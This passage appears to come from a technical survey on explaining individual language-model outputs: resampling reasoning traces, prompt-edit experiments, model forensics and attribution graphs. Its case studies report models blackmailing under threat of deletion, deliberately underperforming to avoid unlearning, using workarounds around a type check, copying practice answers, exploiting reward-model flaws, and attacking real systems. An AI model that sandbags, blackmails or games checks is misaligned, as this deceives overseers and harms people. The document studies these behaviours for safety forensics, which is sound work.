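An investigator can also choose the replacement. Macar and colleagues call a replacement on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if not. To get an on-policy sentence that expresses doubt, for example, they had the model continue the same prefix many times and picked continuations that expressed doubt. They wrote off-policy sentences by hand, or took them from other models or from the same model's reasoning in other runs.

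Researchers inserted sentences meant to discourage the model from blackmail or, in another scenario, whistleblowing. Off-policy sentences had little effect on average, while on-policy sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behaviour. Comparing the text just before and after each insertion suggests that this is because the model ignored off-policy sentences more often. In the blackmail scenario, it continued as if nothing had been inserted after 25 to 28% of the off-policy sentences, compared with 11% of the on-policy ones.

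Some earlier studies edited a model's reasoning by hand, found little change, and concluded that the reasoning had little influence. But the model may have ignored the handwritten sentences because they didn't fit. They also differed in content from the sentences the model generates. A doubt that the model produces in context may be about the plan it is considering, while a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything. Part of the difference in effect may come from how specific the sentences were, regardless of who wrote them.

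On-policy replacements also make the comparison behind a causal claim more realistic. With them, "the battery sentence caused the recommendation" means that the model would have been less likely to recommend B if it had written one of the other things it was likely to write. With a handwritten replacement, the comparison is with something the model might never have written.

### Reasoning that carries a hint

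Resampling can connect the reasoning to the prompt as well as to the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint suggesting a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the probability of the suggested answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they chose one run in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint.

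They then removed the hint from the prompt. For each $i$, they kept the first $i$ sentences of the reasoning and had the model continue from there 100 times. If the answer the hint suggested becomes more likely as they keep more sentences, the reasoning must be pushing the model towards it, because the hint is gone.

The probability usually rose gradually. The researchers call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly biases many small choices. For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often in the hinted runs. Searching for a single sentence that caused the answer would fail in these cases because the cause is spread over the whole trace.

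The hint may not cause the entire rise. The researchers chose runs that ended in the suggested answer, and selecting runs by their ending produces a rising curve on average even without a hint. Comparing the hinted runs with unhinted runs that reached the same wrong answer would separate the effect of the hint from the effect of selection.

The same paper studied a bias in how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differ only in the name. The researchers generated 500 traces for each version, continued each trace once from every sentence, and averaged the change in $p(t)$ over groups of similar sentences. Sentences describing a candidate as overqualified were among those that lowered the probability of an interview the most. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision, although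 99% of the traces containing it ended in a rejection.

### Which step to blame

When a model works as an agent, an engineer may want to know which step, such as a search, tool call or email, caused a failure. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) resamples each step, lets the agent continue to the end, and compares the results with what actually happened. Shah notes that resampling an early, irrelevant step also resamples every later step, including the one that mattered, so the irrelevant step appears to have an effect.

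*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) illustrates this with a four-step example. The first and third steps do nothing. The second is a retrieval that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the fourth is a tool call that copies the retrieved value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The final score is the average of the retrieved value and the tool call's output. In the actual run, both were 1, so the score was 1.

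| Step | Score lost if rerun from this step | Change in expected score at this step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (irrelevant) | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 (retrieval) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 (irrelevant) | 0.05 | 0 |
| 4 (tool call) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The middle column makes the first step look as important as the retrieval. The last column tracks the expected score through the run, as $p(t)$ tracks a probability, and correctly gives both irrelevant steps zero. Mahale's own solution is to reuse the original noise for the later steps. This also gives the irrelevant steps zero, but in one run out of ten it gives the retrieval zero too, because the tool call reverses the value and the retrieval's two effects cancel.

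Shah deals with the problem by blaming the last step at which a rerun still makes a detectable difference, called the point of commitment. In the laptop example, this would be "I recommend B", since 15% of reruns from just before that sentence end in A, although the largest change came one sentence earlier. Mahale applied Shah's rule and the shared-noise measure to 60 simulated runs of the four-step example. The rule always picked the tool call, while the measure picked the retrieval in 52 runs. Mahale regards both answers as defensible, because the rule identifies when the outcome became inevitable and the measure identifies which step made the difference.

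*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) defines commitment as the point after which one answer's probability stays above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the laptop run commits at the battery sentence. Across sixteen models and four benchmarks, the timing of commitment varied about twice as much between traces from the same model on the same task as between models. A model's typical timing is therefore a poor guide to when a particular run committed.

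They also compare the total movement of the probabilities with the net change. In the laptop run, both are 0.60. In the run where the reasoning didn't cite the two notes, the probability of B fell from 0.90 to 0.20 and then rose to 1, a total movement of 1.50 for a net change of 0.10. Someone who looked only at the start and end would think little had happened.

Following $p(t)$ can also divide credit unfairly when two steps are jointly necessary. Shah built a test in which a run fails only if two separate steps both go wrong, each with probability 0.3. The probability of failure starts at 0.09, rises to 0.30 when the first step goes wrong, and reaches 1 when the second does. This credits the second step with 0.70 and the first with only 0.21, although both were equally necessary. Shah's estimate of the Shapley value gave them nearly equal credit, at 0.45 and 0.44.

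### Why that step, and why it mattered

Suppose an investigator has established that the battery sentence made the recommendation of B likely. There are still two things to explain.

One question is why the model wrote that sentence. The sentence had a probability of 0.30, which depends on the prompt, the first sentence and the weights. If the prompt mentions that the user travels a lot, removing that detail might lower the probability to 0.05, and the detail would then be part of the explanation. But the model could have written a different sentence after the same prefix, and on Lewis's view of chance, nothing further explains why it wrote this one rather than another.

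Resampling also doesn't show why the sentence raised the probability of B to 0.85. Perhaps the prompt lists a longer battery life for B, and the model compared the two figures. Or perhaps the model associates B's brand with long battery life and would have recommended B regardless of the figures in the prompt. The values 0.40, 0.45, 0.85 and 1.00 fit both explanations. Sampling more continuations from the same prompt won't distinguish between them, but swapping the two battery figures in the prompt might.

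## Testing explanations of one incident by editing the prompt

Investigators use controlled experiments to explain surprising transcripts. They read the transcript, form a hypothesis about the cause, edit the prompt to change only that cause, and run the model many times on each version to compare how often the behaviour occurs. For example, they might swap two figures in a prompt to see whether a recommendation changes. The hypothesis can also be about how the model interprets a passage, which attribution scores would not reveal.

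### From one transcript to an experiment

Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining an animation script that contained the function `randomNum(max, min)`. It said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, but the function returns values from 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses to the same prompt. An investigator suspected that the parameter names caused the mistake, since "max" and "min" suggest the ends of a range. After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

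The investigator was itself an AI agent. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that finds and explains unexpected behaviour in four steps:

1. Sample 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations.
2. Have a second model read the responses and flag an unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an agent run 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt and measures how much the rate of the behaviour changes.
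4. Have a separate judge model score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

An investigation costs about one or two dollars. In one, a model had turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The agent traced this to the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy.

Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong, so they rely only on the measured rates. From each investigation they take up to four claims that an edit changes the rate by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. With 30 responses per version, chance would almost never produce a gap of 50 points. They also exclude edits that changed several things at once and behaviours that shift for no apparent reason,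 such as a character's name changing from Sarah to Anna after a slight rewording.

### Explanations as predictions

The labelled claims make it possible to grade explanations by their counterfactual simulatability, meaning whether they help someone predict what the model would do on related prompts. Someone told that "the parameter names misled the model" would predict that "upper" and "lower" would cause the same mistake and that "multiplier" and "offset" would not, and both predictions are correct.

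The standard measures how well an explanation captures a tendency, so an explanation can score well and still be false of one run. In the run where the reasoning never cited the two notes, the explanation "the model answered B because of the notes" is false, but it would still help someone predict what happens in most other runs when the notes are removed.

Karvonen and colleagues used their claims to test three tools that read a network's activations. One answers questions about activations in ordinary language, one writes descriptions of them, and one lists the features active at each token. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a claim, with or without a tool, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same for two target models, with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro making the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 spent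 a night optimizing each tool's prompts and settings.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but these were mostly visible in the transcript anyway. Among claims whose edit changed the behaviour, the written descriptions explicitly stated that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases.

This result has several limitations, most of which Karvonen and colleagues discuss. Anyone who can run the model can try the edit directly, so the test is only a proxy for harder cases, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected the model's behaviour. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and more sophisticated ones may have clearer internal representations. The tools could only read activations, so the test doesn't cover methods that change them. Nobody knows how well a perfect tool would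 have done, because some edits may have effects that no one could predict.

Still, the result matters for statements like "the model thought it had permission", which are reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently without that belief. That is a causal claim, and Karvonen and colleagues conclude that, for now, causal claims based on these tools' outputs are only suggestive evidence.

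They also trained two models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. On new investigations, both models improved substantially, to about the level of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. Both also improved substantially on questions with planted hints, which the training had not included. In a test with two small models, neither had an advantage in predicting itself, because each model trained on data about the other predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did. Training models to write open-ended explanations had mixed results. For example, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. An investigator who asks a model why it did something should therefore treat the answer as one more hypothesis to test.

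### A coding agent that avoided tedious work

Prompt edits are also a main method of model forensics, the investigation of why a model took a concerning action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026), an essay arguing for this work, distinguishes mistakes, where an AI system causes harm without realizing it, from misalignment, where it knowingly goes against the user's intent. If a coding agent mistakenly deletes the code that monitors it, a filter that blocks destructive commands may be enough to prevent a repeat, but an agent that deleted the code on purpose would look for a way around the filter.

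In one of the essay's cases, Moonshot's model Kimi K2 Thinking was asked to set up an automatic type check in a software library and then commit a small file. The library already contained many type errors, so the check blocked the commit. The model could either fix all the errors or violate its instructions by using a workaround. It used a workaround in 13% of runs, and its reasoning often mentioned how much work the fixes would take.

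The investigators first asked whether the model was avoiding effort or had misunderstood the task:

- If it was avoiding effort, it should use workarounds less often when there are fewer errors. The rate did fall smoothly as they reduced the number of errors.
- If it mistakenly thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes say so when asked about the situation in the third person. It never did.

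They then tested whether the model knew that the developer would disapprove of the workaround, since a model that knew this might try to hide what it had done. They let the model choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one, which would catch it. The model did not choose the narrow review more often after a workaround than after fixing the errors properly.

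They concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They acknowledge that the second conclusion is weaker, because the model may have suspected a test, found the choice of review confusing, or been willing to cut corners but not to cover it up. *Model Incrimination* (2026), which presents this case among six test environments, also describes the second result as an absence of evidence, with confounds that limit confidence.

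The first half also has a gap, because the workaround rate could depend on the number of errors even if the total amount of work had no influence on the model's choice. Suppose the model had a 0.3% chance of switching to a workaround at each error, regardless of how many were left. With 50 errors, about 14% of runs would end in a workaround, and the rate would fall smoothly with fewer errors. One could check this by looking at whether workarounds come at random points in the task or before the model has tried to fix anything.

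### A model that underperformed on a test

Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) investigated a case with a more alarming suspected motive. They gave DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, ten easy arithmetic questions and a documentation file. According to the file, the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%, and would train it to forget arithmetic. R1 deliberately underperformed in 60.5% of runs. When the file attached the same consequences to a score below 50%, R1 underperformed in only 5 of 432 runs, so it could do the arithmetic.

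R1 might have been trying to avoid the consequences. But its reasoning was full of confusion about whether the user wanted a high score or a low one, so it might also have taken the file as an instruction to do badly. Singh and colleagues tested this with two sets of edits that clarified what the user wanted without telling the model to do its best:

- The first set removed a sentence about deciding whether the model could be deployed, marked the threat as a comment for developers only, and made the file longer.
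- The second moved the threat into a log of past changes, with a note that the policy still applied but that models were not supposed to see it.

Combining edits reduced the rate to 4.2% for R1 and from 31.6% to zero for OpenAI's o3. Singh and colleagues concluded that confusion about the user's intent explained nearly all the underperformance in both models.

A researcher who had worked on a more extensive study of o3 in a similar test disputed this in a comment. In that study, o3 underperformed when a high score threatened its deployment or its abilities, but not when a high score had other consequences. The critic argued that if o3 were simply confused, the other consequences should have confused it too. Singh and colleagues replied that the prompt said the test would be used to decide on deployment, and that only a threat about deployment conflicts with that statement. The critic then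 posted results for prompts without the statement. On many of them, o3 still underperformed when threatened with losing deployment or with unlearning, but did not significantly underperform with the other consequences. Singh and colleagues accepted that this answered their objection. They also said they had worded their conclusion about o3 too strongly, though they stood by the one about R1.

They still disagreed about what it means when an edit makes a behaviour disappear. The critic expected that some combination of edits would almost always remove a behaviour, so people could explain away any misbehaviour as confusion. Singh and colleagues answered that they had aimed their edits at confusion alone, and had developed them on R1 before applying them unchanged to o3. This is a good reply to the charge that they searched for a convenient result, but it doesn't establish that the edits changed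 only the confusion. For example, a longer file may make the threat less prominent, and a model may treat a threat differently if the developers tried to hide it.

Both sides could be right about o3. Suppose it underperforms only when the user's wishes are unclear and the threat concerns either deployment or its abilities. Removing either condition would bring the rate of underperformance to zero. Confusion about the user's wishes and the threat would then both be but-for causes, and "o3 was confused" would be only part of the explanation.

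### From a changed rate to one run

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarizes experiments by Hopman and colleagues on the tendency of models to blackmail someone when threatened with deletion. The prompt included an instruction to analyse the situation and what it implied for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that instruction reduced blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% of runs to 18%. Opus 4.1 is an older model, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. The threat may also matter, since *Propensity Inference* (2026) reports that threats and conflicting goals made unsanctioned behaviour more common in its own test environments.

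If a run with the instruction ended in blackmail, these rates imply a 79% to 95% chance that the instruction was a but-for cause, meaning that the run would not have ended in blackmail without it. Suppose 100 runs with the instruction are repeated without it, using the same sampling noise, and 86 of the originals and 18 of the repeats end in blackmail. At most 18 of the 86 blackmail runs would still end in blackmail without the instruction, so it was a but-for cause in at least 68 of them (79%). Only 82 of the repeats avoid blackmail, so it was a but-for cause in at most 82 (95%).

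In general, if an edit lowers the rate from $p_1$ to $p_0$, then

$$1 - \frac{p_0}{p_1} \;\le\; \text{share of runs that depended on what the edit changed} \;\le\; \min\left(1,\; \frac{1 - p_0}{p_1}\right)$$

where the share is out of the runs that showed the behaviour on the original prompt.

Singh and colleagues also studied a case with smaller effects. Kimi K2.5 had to improve a company's funding pitch, and found a legal review in the company's files showing that the main client was using the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model warned the investors in 65% of runs. The next table shows the formula's results for this case and the earlier ones.

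| Edit | Rate before | Rate after | Share that depended on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rename the function's parameters | 87% | 3% | 96–100% |
| clarify what the user wants (R1) | 60.5% | 4.2% | 93–100% |
| remove the instruction to analyse the situation | 86% | 18% | 79–95% |
| replace the ethically troubling content | 65% | 35% | 46–100% |
| remove a sentence about an unsupervised workflow | 65% | 51% | 22–75% |
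| change Myanmar to Sweden | 65% | 59% | 9–63% |

The inference to a single run is safe when the edit reduces the rate to near zero, because then almost none of the runs would have shown the behaviour anyway. The original rate hardly matters. If a behaviour occurs in 15% of runs and an edit eliminates it, every one of those runs depended on what the edit changed. CHIVE would label that claim false because the rate fell by only 15 percentage points. Its thresholds suit its purpose of testing predictions about rates, but an investigator explaining one rare incident should look at the ratio of the two rates rather than the difference.

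The figures in the table are correct only if the measured rates are exact. One mistake in a version's 30 responses is compatible with a true mistake rate of up to about 17%. At that rate, the lower limit in the first row would be about 80%, so a claim about a single incident may need several hundred runs.

If the rate stays well above zero without the factor, the factor may not have contributed to the output in the run under investigation. The sentence about an unsupervised workflow raised the rate of warnings by 14 points, but in at least a quarter of the runs with a warning, the model would have given one without it. In those runs, the sentence raised the probability of a warning but played no part in producing it, like Billy's missed throw. An investigator can use the transcript to narrow this down, for example by resampling from points inside the reasoning to see whether the warning became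 likely at a passage about the workflow.

A rate that barely changes can also mislead, because other causes may hide the effect of the one removed. Changing Myanmar to Sweden in the original prompt did not significantly change the rate of warnings. After Singh and colleagues had removed several other reasons for a warning, including a cue that the pitch was misleading, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. The country could therefore influence the model, but the other reasons usually made up for its absence. Someone who tested each factor separately would have dismissed the country as a cause.

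Inferring a tendency from one run is just as risky as the reverse. Anthropic (2026) reinvestigated four incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during security exercises. In one, an internal research model realized that its target was real and immediately stopped. But when Anthropic resampled the transcript, the model kept attacking in most of the other continuations. Anthropic called the stop a possible "lucky outcome".

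### Edits that change too much or too little

Even when an edit reduces the rate of a behavior to zero, it shows only that something the edit changed mattered. Singh and colleagues replaced the surveillance content in the legal review with mundane material, and the warnings stopped completely. The surveillance content was clearly a but-for cause, but the result doesn't identify which aspect of it mattered. Their narrower edit, which replaced the surveillance of people with the surveillance of vehicles, was meant to remove the ethical concern. To check, they required the model to justify its changes to the pitch. The justifications no longer mentioned human rights, but 26% still gave some ethical reason, down from 84%. The edit had removed most but not all of the ethical concern, so the fall from 65% to 35% may understate that concern's effect.

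The model's justifications were useful for checking the edit but were poor evidence of the causes. Before the edit, the model cited protecting investors in every justification and legal compliance in 97%, both more often than ethics. But edits aimed at those two reasons lowered the rate by only about 10 percentage points each.

An edit that adds something is harder to interpret than one that removes something. In another case from *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a general prompt for solving mathematics problems but often copied in the answers to the practice set. When the investigators made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. They took this as evidence of poor judgement rather than deliberate cheating. However, a model that was cheating deliberately might also stop if it had to report on itself every turn,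 so the result doesn't show what caused the behaviour, even though the requirement is useful for preventing it.

Edits that only partly removed ambiguity made Anthropic's most serious incident harder to explain. The prompt had told Claude Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The model uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Its reasoning repeatedly described everything as a simulation, and Anthropic first reported this belief as the cause. Anthropic later reran parts of the transcript with edited evidence. When the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now considers the reasoning biased towards the simulation story, and regrets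 having made strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

If the belief had caused the attack, weakening it should have made the attack less likely, so the result counts against the original explanation. It isn't decisive, because the milder edits may have left the belief mostly intact, and the edit most likely to remove it did stop the attack.

Any one edit can have side effects, so investigators try several that are unlikely to share them. *Model Incrimination* treats agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence, since nobody has access to the true cause. In the R1 case, one set of edits lengthened the file and the other revealed that the developers had tried to hide the threat. It would be a coincidence if these unrelated side effects both reduced underperformance.

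### Records needed to rerun an incident

All these experiments require the investigator to recreate the original conditions. For a chatbot, the prompt and the model may be enough. An agent also reads files, searches databases and uses outside services, all of which may have changed by the time anyone investigates. The requirements in *If we had a misalignment warning shot* and in Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, suggest keeping at least:

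- the full text that the model received, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents
- the message history, with every tool call and its result
- a snapshot of the file system and of any database the agent could search
- the exact version of the model and the settings of the software around it

An investigator can use these records to measure rates. To find out what this run would have done under the same noise, the investigator also needs the random number generator's states and repeatable computation.

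The model's version is the hardest item for outsiders to establish. A provider may update a model without announcing it, and the experiments would then test a different model from the one in the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list proving a model's version reliably as an open problem. They also note that the records are usually split between organizations. In their example, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs and the document store, so it can test whether a corrupted document was responsible. Only the provider can check whether someone tampered with the training data, and a regulator may see only the inputs and outputs.

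Live services are another obstacle, because nobody can restore a website to its state on the day of the incident. A language model can simulate the missing results, but the model being tested may behave differently in a simulated environment. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right this time, Anthropic is cautious about what the test implies for real systems.

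### Is a motive a cause?

The explanation of Kimi K2 Thinking's workarounds was laziness, but none of the experiments changed the model's laziness. The investigators changed the number of errors, the wording of a question and the options for review, and found a pattern in how the model's behaviour depended on them.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines motives as simple factors that help explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. It compares this to the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. On this definition, a motive such as laziness summarises many counterfactuals, much like the fragility of a glass. If a tap breaks a glass, calling the glass fragile adds that a similar tap would have broken it on other occasions, and suggests that the tap need not have been hard.

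"Because the model was lazy" is informative in the same way. It rules out a misunderstanding and implies that fewer errors would have made the workaround less likely. The actual causes in this run were the errors, the check that blocked the commit, and whichever sentences in the reasoning led to the workaround. Laziness can't explain why this run was among the 13% with a workaround, because the model had the same disposition in the other 87%.

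People easily read more than this into words like "lazy" or "deceptive". Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* that many studies of human-like misalignment don't yet provide a robust basis for safety decisions. A network may not have anything as unified as a human motive. According to the forensics essay, one circuit could drive a behaviour while another represents a negative judgement of it.

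A motive could still turn out to be a cause in the full sense. If an internal state represented the effort the fixes would take, and changing that state alone removed the workaround, the state would belong in the causal model alongside the errors. Editing the prompt can't establish this, because edits affect the network's internal states only through the text.

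## Tracing the computation inside the network

A researcher with access to the weights can test whether one of the network's internal states influenced the answer by changing that state without changing the prompt. Sampling noise can't affect the result for a single token, because the network computes the probabilities before the sampler picks a token.

### Copying one state between two runs

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains the standard method, activation patching, using the prompts "The manager" and "The managers". The next word should be "is" after the singular and "are" after the plural. To find out whether a particular component, such as an attention head, carries this information, a researcher can:

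1. Run the network on "The managers" and save the component's activation.
2. Run it on "The manager" and record how far the logit of "is" exceeds that of "are".
3. Run it on "The manager" again, overwrite the component's activation with the saved one, and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how much the difference between the two logits has changed.

If the lead of "is" shrinks, the component's state affected that lead. Ablation instead removes the component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many texts. The average is often the better choice because the component's activation may never normally be zero.

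A component's measured effect depends on the direction of the copying. Suppose that each note in the two-note example affects the answer through its own component. In noising, we run the network with both notes and overwrite the first component's state with its state from a run without notes. The probability of B falls from 0.90 to 0.85. In denoising, we run the network without notes and copy in the first component's state from the run with both. The probability of B rises from 0.20 to 0.85. The same component therefore has an effect of 0.05 or 0.65, depending on the state of the rest of the network.

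Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two measurements differ by an interaction term:

$$\text{noising effect} = \text{denoising effect} + \text{interaction}, \qquad 0.05 = 0.65 - 0.60$$

The interaction can be just as large in a real network. In GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, the attention head with the largest denoising effect on one task scored 2.58 logits by denoising but only 0.29 by noising, which ranked it twelfth of 144 heads. Denoising, in turn, showed almost no effect for heads that detect repeated names, because those heads matter only when other heads are using their output. An investigator should report both effects, as with the two gains for each note.

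### Attribution graphs

Patching tests components that the researcher has already picked out, and a single component often plays many unrelated roles. An attribution graph is an attempt to map the whole computation behind one token on one prompt, using units that people can interpret. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one in five steps:

1. Train a substitute for the network's feed-forward operations, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of millions of features, of which only a hundred or so are active at each token. A feature gets its input at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output at that layer and all later ones.
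2. Run the original network on the prompt and add error nodes, which make up the difference between its activations and the substitute's. Keep the attention patterns from this run fixed.
3. Compute the direct effect of every active feature, prompt token and error node on every later feature and on the output logits.
4. Prune the nodes and connections that contribute little to the output.
5. Group features with similar meanings by hand, and test the resulting account by changing those features in the original network.

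The third step is simple because everything between features is now linear. The effect of a source $s$ on a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The effects arriving at a feature add up to its total input, which determines whether and how strongly it activates.

This has an advantage over but-for tests. A backup feature that did nothing on this run gets no credit, because an inactive feature has $a_s = 0$. Attention patterns are also fixed, so a head can't change where it attends when we measure one feature's contribution. This is like holding fixed that Billy's rock doesn't hit the bottle.

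The error nodes limit how much a graph can explain. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs, and nobody can say what they represent. Without them, the largest substitute for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. Adding them makes the outputs match exactly but leaves part of the computation unexplained. In one example graph, 61% of the influence from the prompt to the output avoided error nodes. When the model refused a garbled request for password-stealing software, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why it refused.

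Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the graph's nodes, and the share of behaviour the graph explains falls by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often still remain.

Newer substitutes have improved these scores only slightly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four designs on 100 prompts. The best design scored 0.04 higher than one that treats each layer separately on the share of influence that avoids error nodes, and 0.008 higher on a more lenient measure.

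### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might have worked out the state first or memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, features for Dallas promoted features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

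The researchers then intervened on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is good evidence that the state features influence the answer, but it doesn't show how much of this particular "Austin" came through Texas and how much through the direct route. The suppression also did more than remove the Texas features, because the researchers set their activations to negative multiples of their original values. The result therefore compares active Texas features with Texas features pushed below zero, a state that may never occur naturally.

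Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also found parallel routes on almost every prompt, so duplicates and backups are likely a common problem in networks.

A graph's predictions become less reliable as they span more layers. Ameisen and colleagues compared the predicted influence between pairs of features with the effect of removing the earlier one, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. But when they made the same change to the original network and the substitute, the results were similar one layer later and diverged considerably over further layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the same change should have the same effect in the substitute as in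 the original.

### The graph stops at the logits

A graph ends at the logits, so it explains why a token was probable but not why the sampler drew it. An experiment by Lindsey and colleagues illustrates the difference. They studied a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scores answers during training. These included a preference for answers that tell people to call 911 when the topic is law, and a preference for answers that tell people to vote.

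A user asked a model for the top law schools. The model listed five, then added a reminder to call 911 after witnessing a crime. When researchers sampled 50 new continuations from the end of the list, the model gave the 911 reminder in 42% of them and told the user to vote in 56%.

The researchers traced the first word after the list. Features for the scoring program's flaws and features for law promoted openings such as "remember" and "by the way". These features also activated features for contacting the authorities and for voting. Suppressing the flaw-related features reduced the 911 reminder to 6% of samples and the voting reminder to zero.

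If we treat either reminder as the outcome class, its rate fell from 98% to 6%. If these rates are exact, the formula for prompt edits implies that 94 to 96% of the runs with a reminder depended on what the suppression changed. This is strong evidence that any one such run did. But the graph can't explain why this run produced the 911 reminder rather than the one about voting, because the model could have produced either and the random draws determined which.

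### Where the model attends, and why

Fixing the attention patterns makes the calculation linear but leaves out why the network moved information from one place to another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answered B. The graph correctly traced this answer to features on the token "B" in the list of options. But A and C were in the list too, and the graph doesn't show why the model chose B over them, because the choice depended on which option the attention heads drew information from.

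Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this step. Before the softmax, an attention head's score for a pair of positions depends on two vectors. The query comes from the position that receives the information, and the key comes from the position that may supply it. If each vector is approximately a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

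$$\text{score} \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; f_i^{\top} W f_j$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of features $i$ and $j$ at the two positions, $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the features' vectors, and $W$ is fixed by the head's weights. The full expression also has bias and error terms. The largest terms show which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention to that position.

For the question about the war, the important terms involved a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. The researchers tested this by suppressing the feature there and adding it to the tokens of another option, and the results supported their account. That account comes much closer to answering "Why B rather than A?"

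The extension has two main limitations. First, positions compete for a head's attention, so explaining why the head attended to B may also require explaining why it didn't attend elsewhere. Researchers still have to look for those effects by hand. Second, the method uses a different set of features, whose connections through feed-forward layers are no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only for inputs very close to the original prompt.

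Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring networks' features, now offers graphs of Qwen3-1.7B in which interpretable units replace both the attention and feed-forward operations. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further to make its attention sparse, but still fixes the attention patterns when computing a graph.

Graphs also leave out inactive features, and sometimes the inactivity needs explaining. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model makes up a fact about someone with a familiar name, it does so partly because the "can't answer" features stayed inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. As with other contrasts, they needed a case in which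 the alternative happened.

### One graph for each token

A graph covers only one of the hundreds of tokens in a long answer, but it can trace that token to a cause much earlier in the text. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ended with "rabbit". The graph for that word led back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing those features affected the final word only when the change was made at the line break.

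However, a graph like the one for "rabbit" treats every token the model has already written as an input and doesn't show what caused it. Suppose the two notes lead the model to cite them in its reasoning, and the citation then leads to the answer B. A graph for "B" could trace the answer back only as far as the citation. Tracing the citation back to the notes would require a second graph. Scoring the notes with the reasoning held fixed would also miss their effect through the citation.

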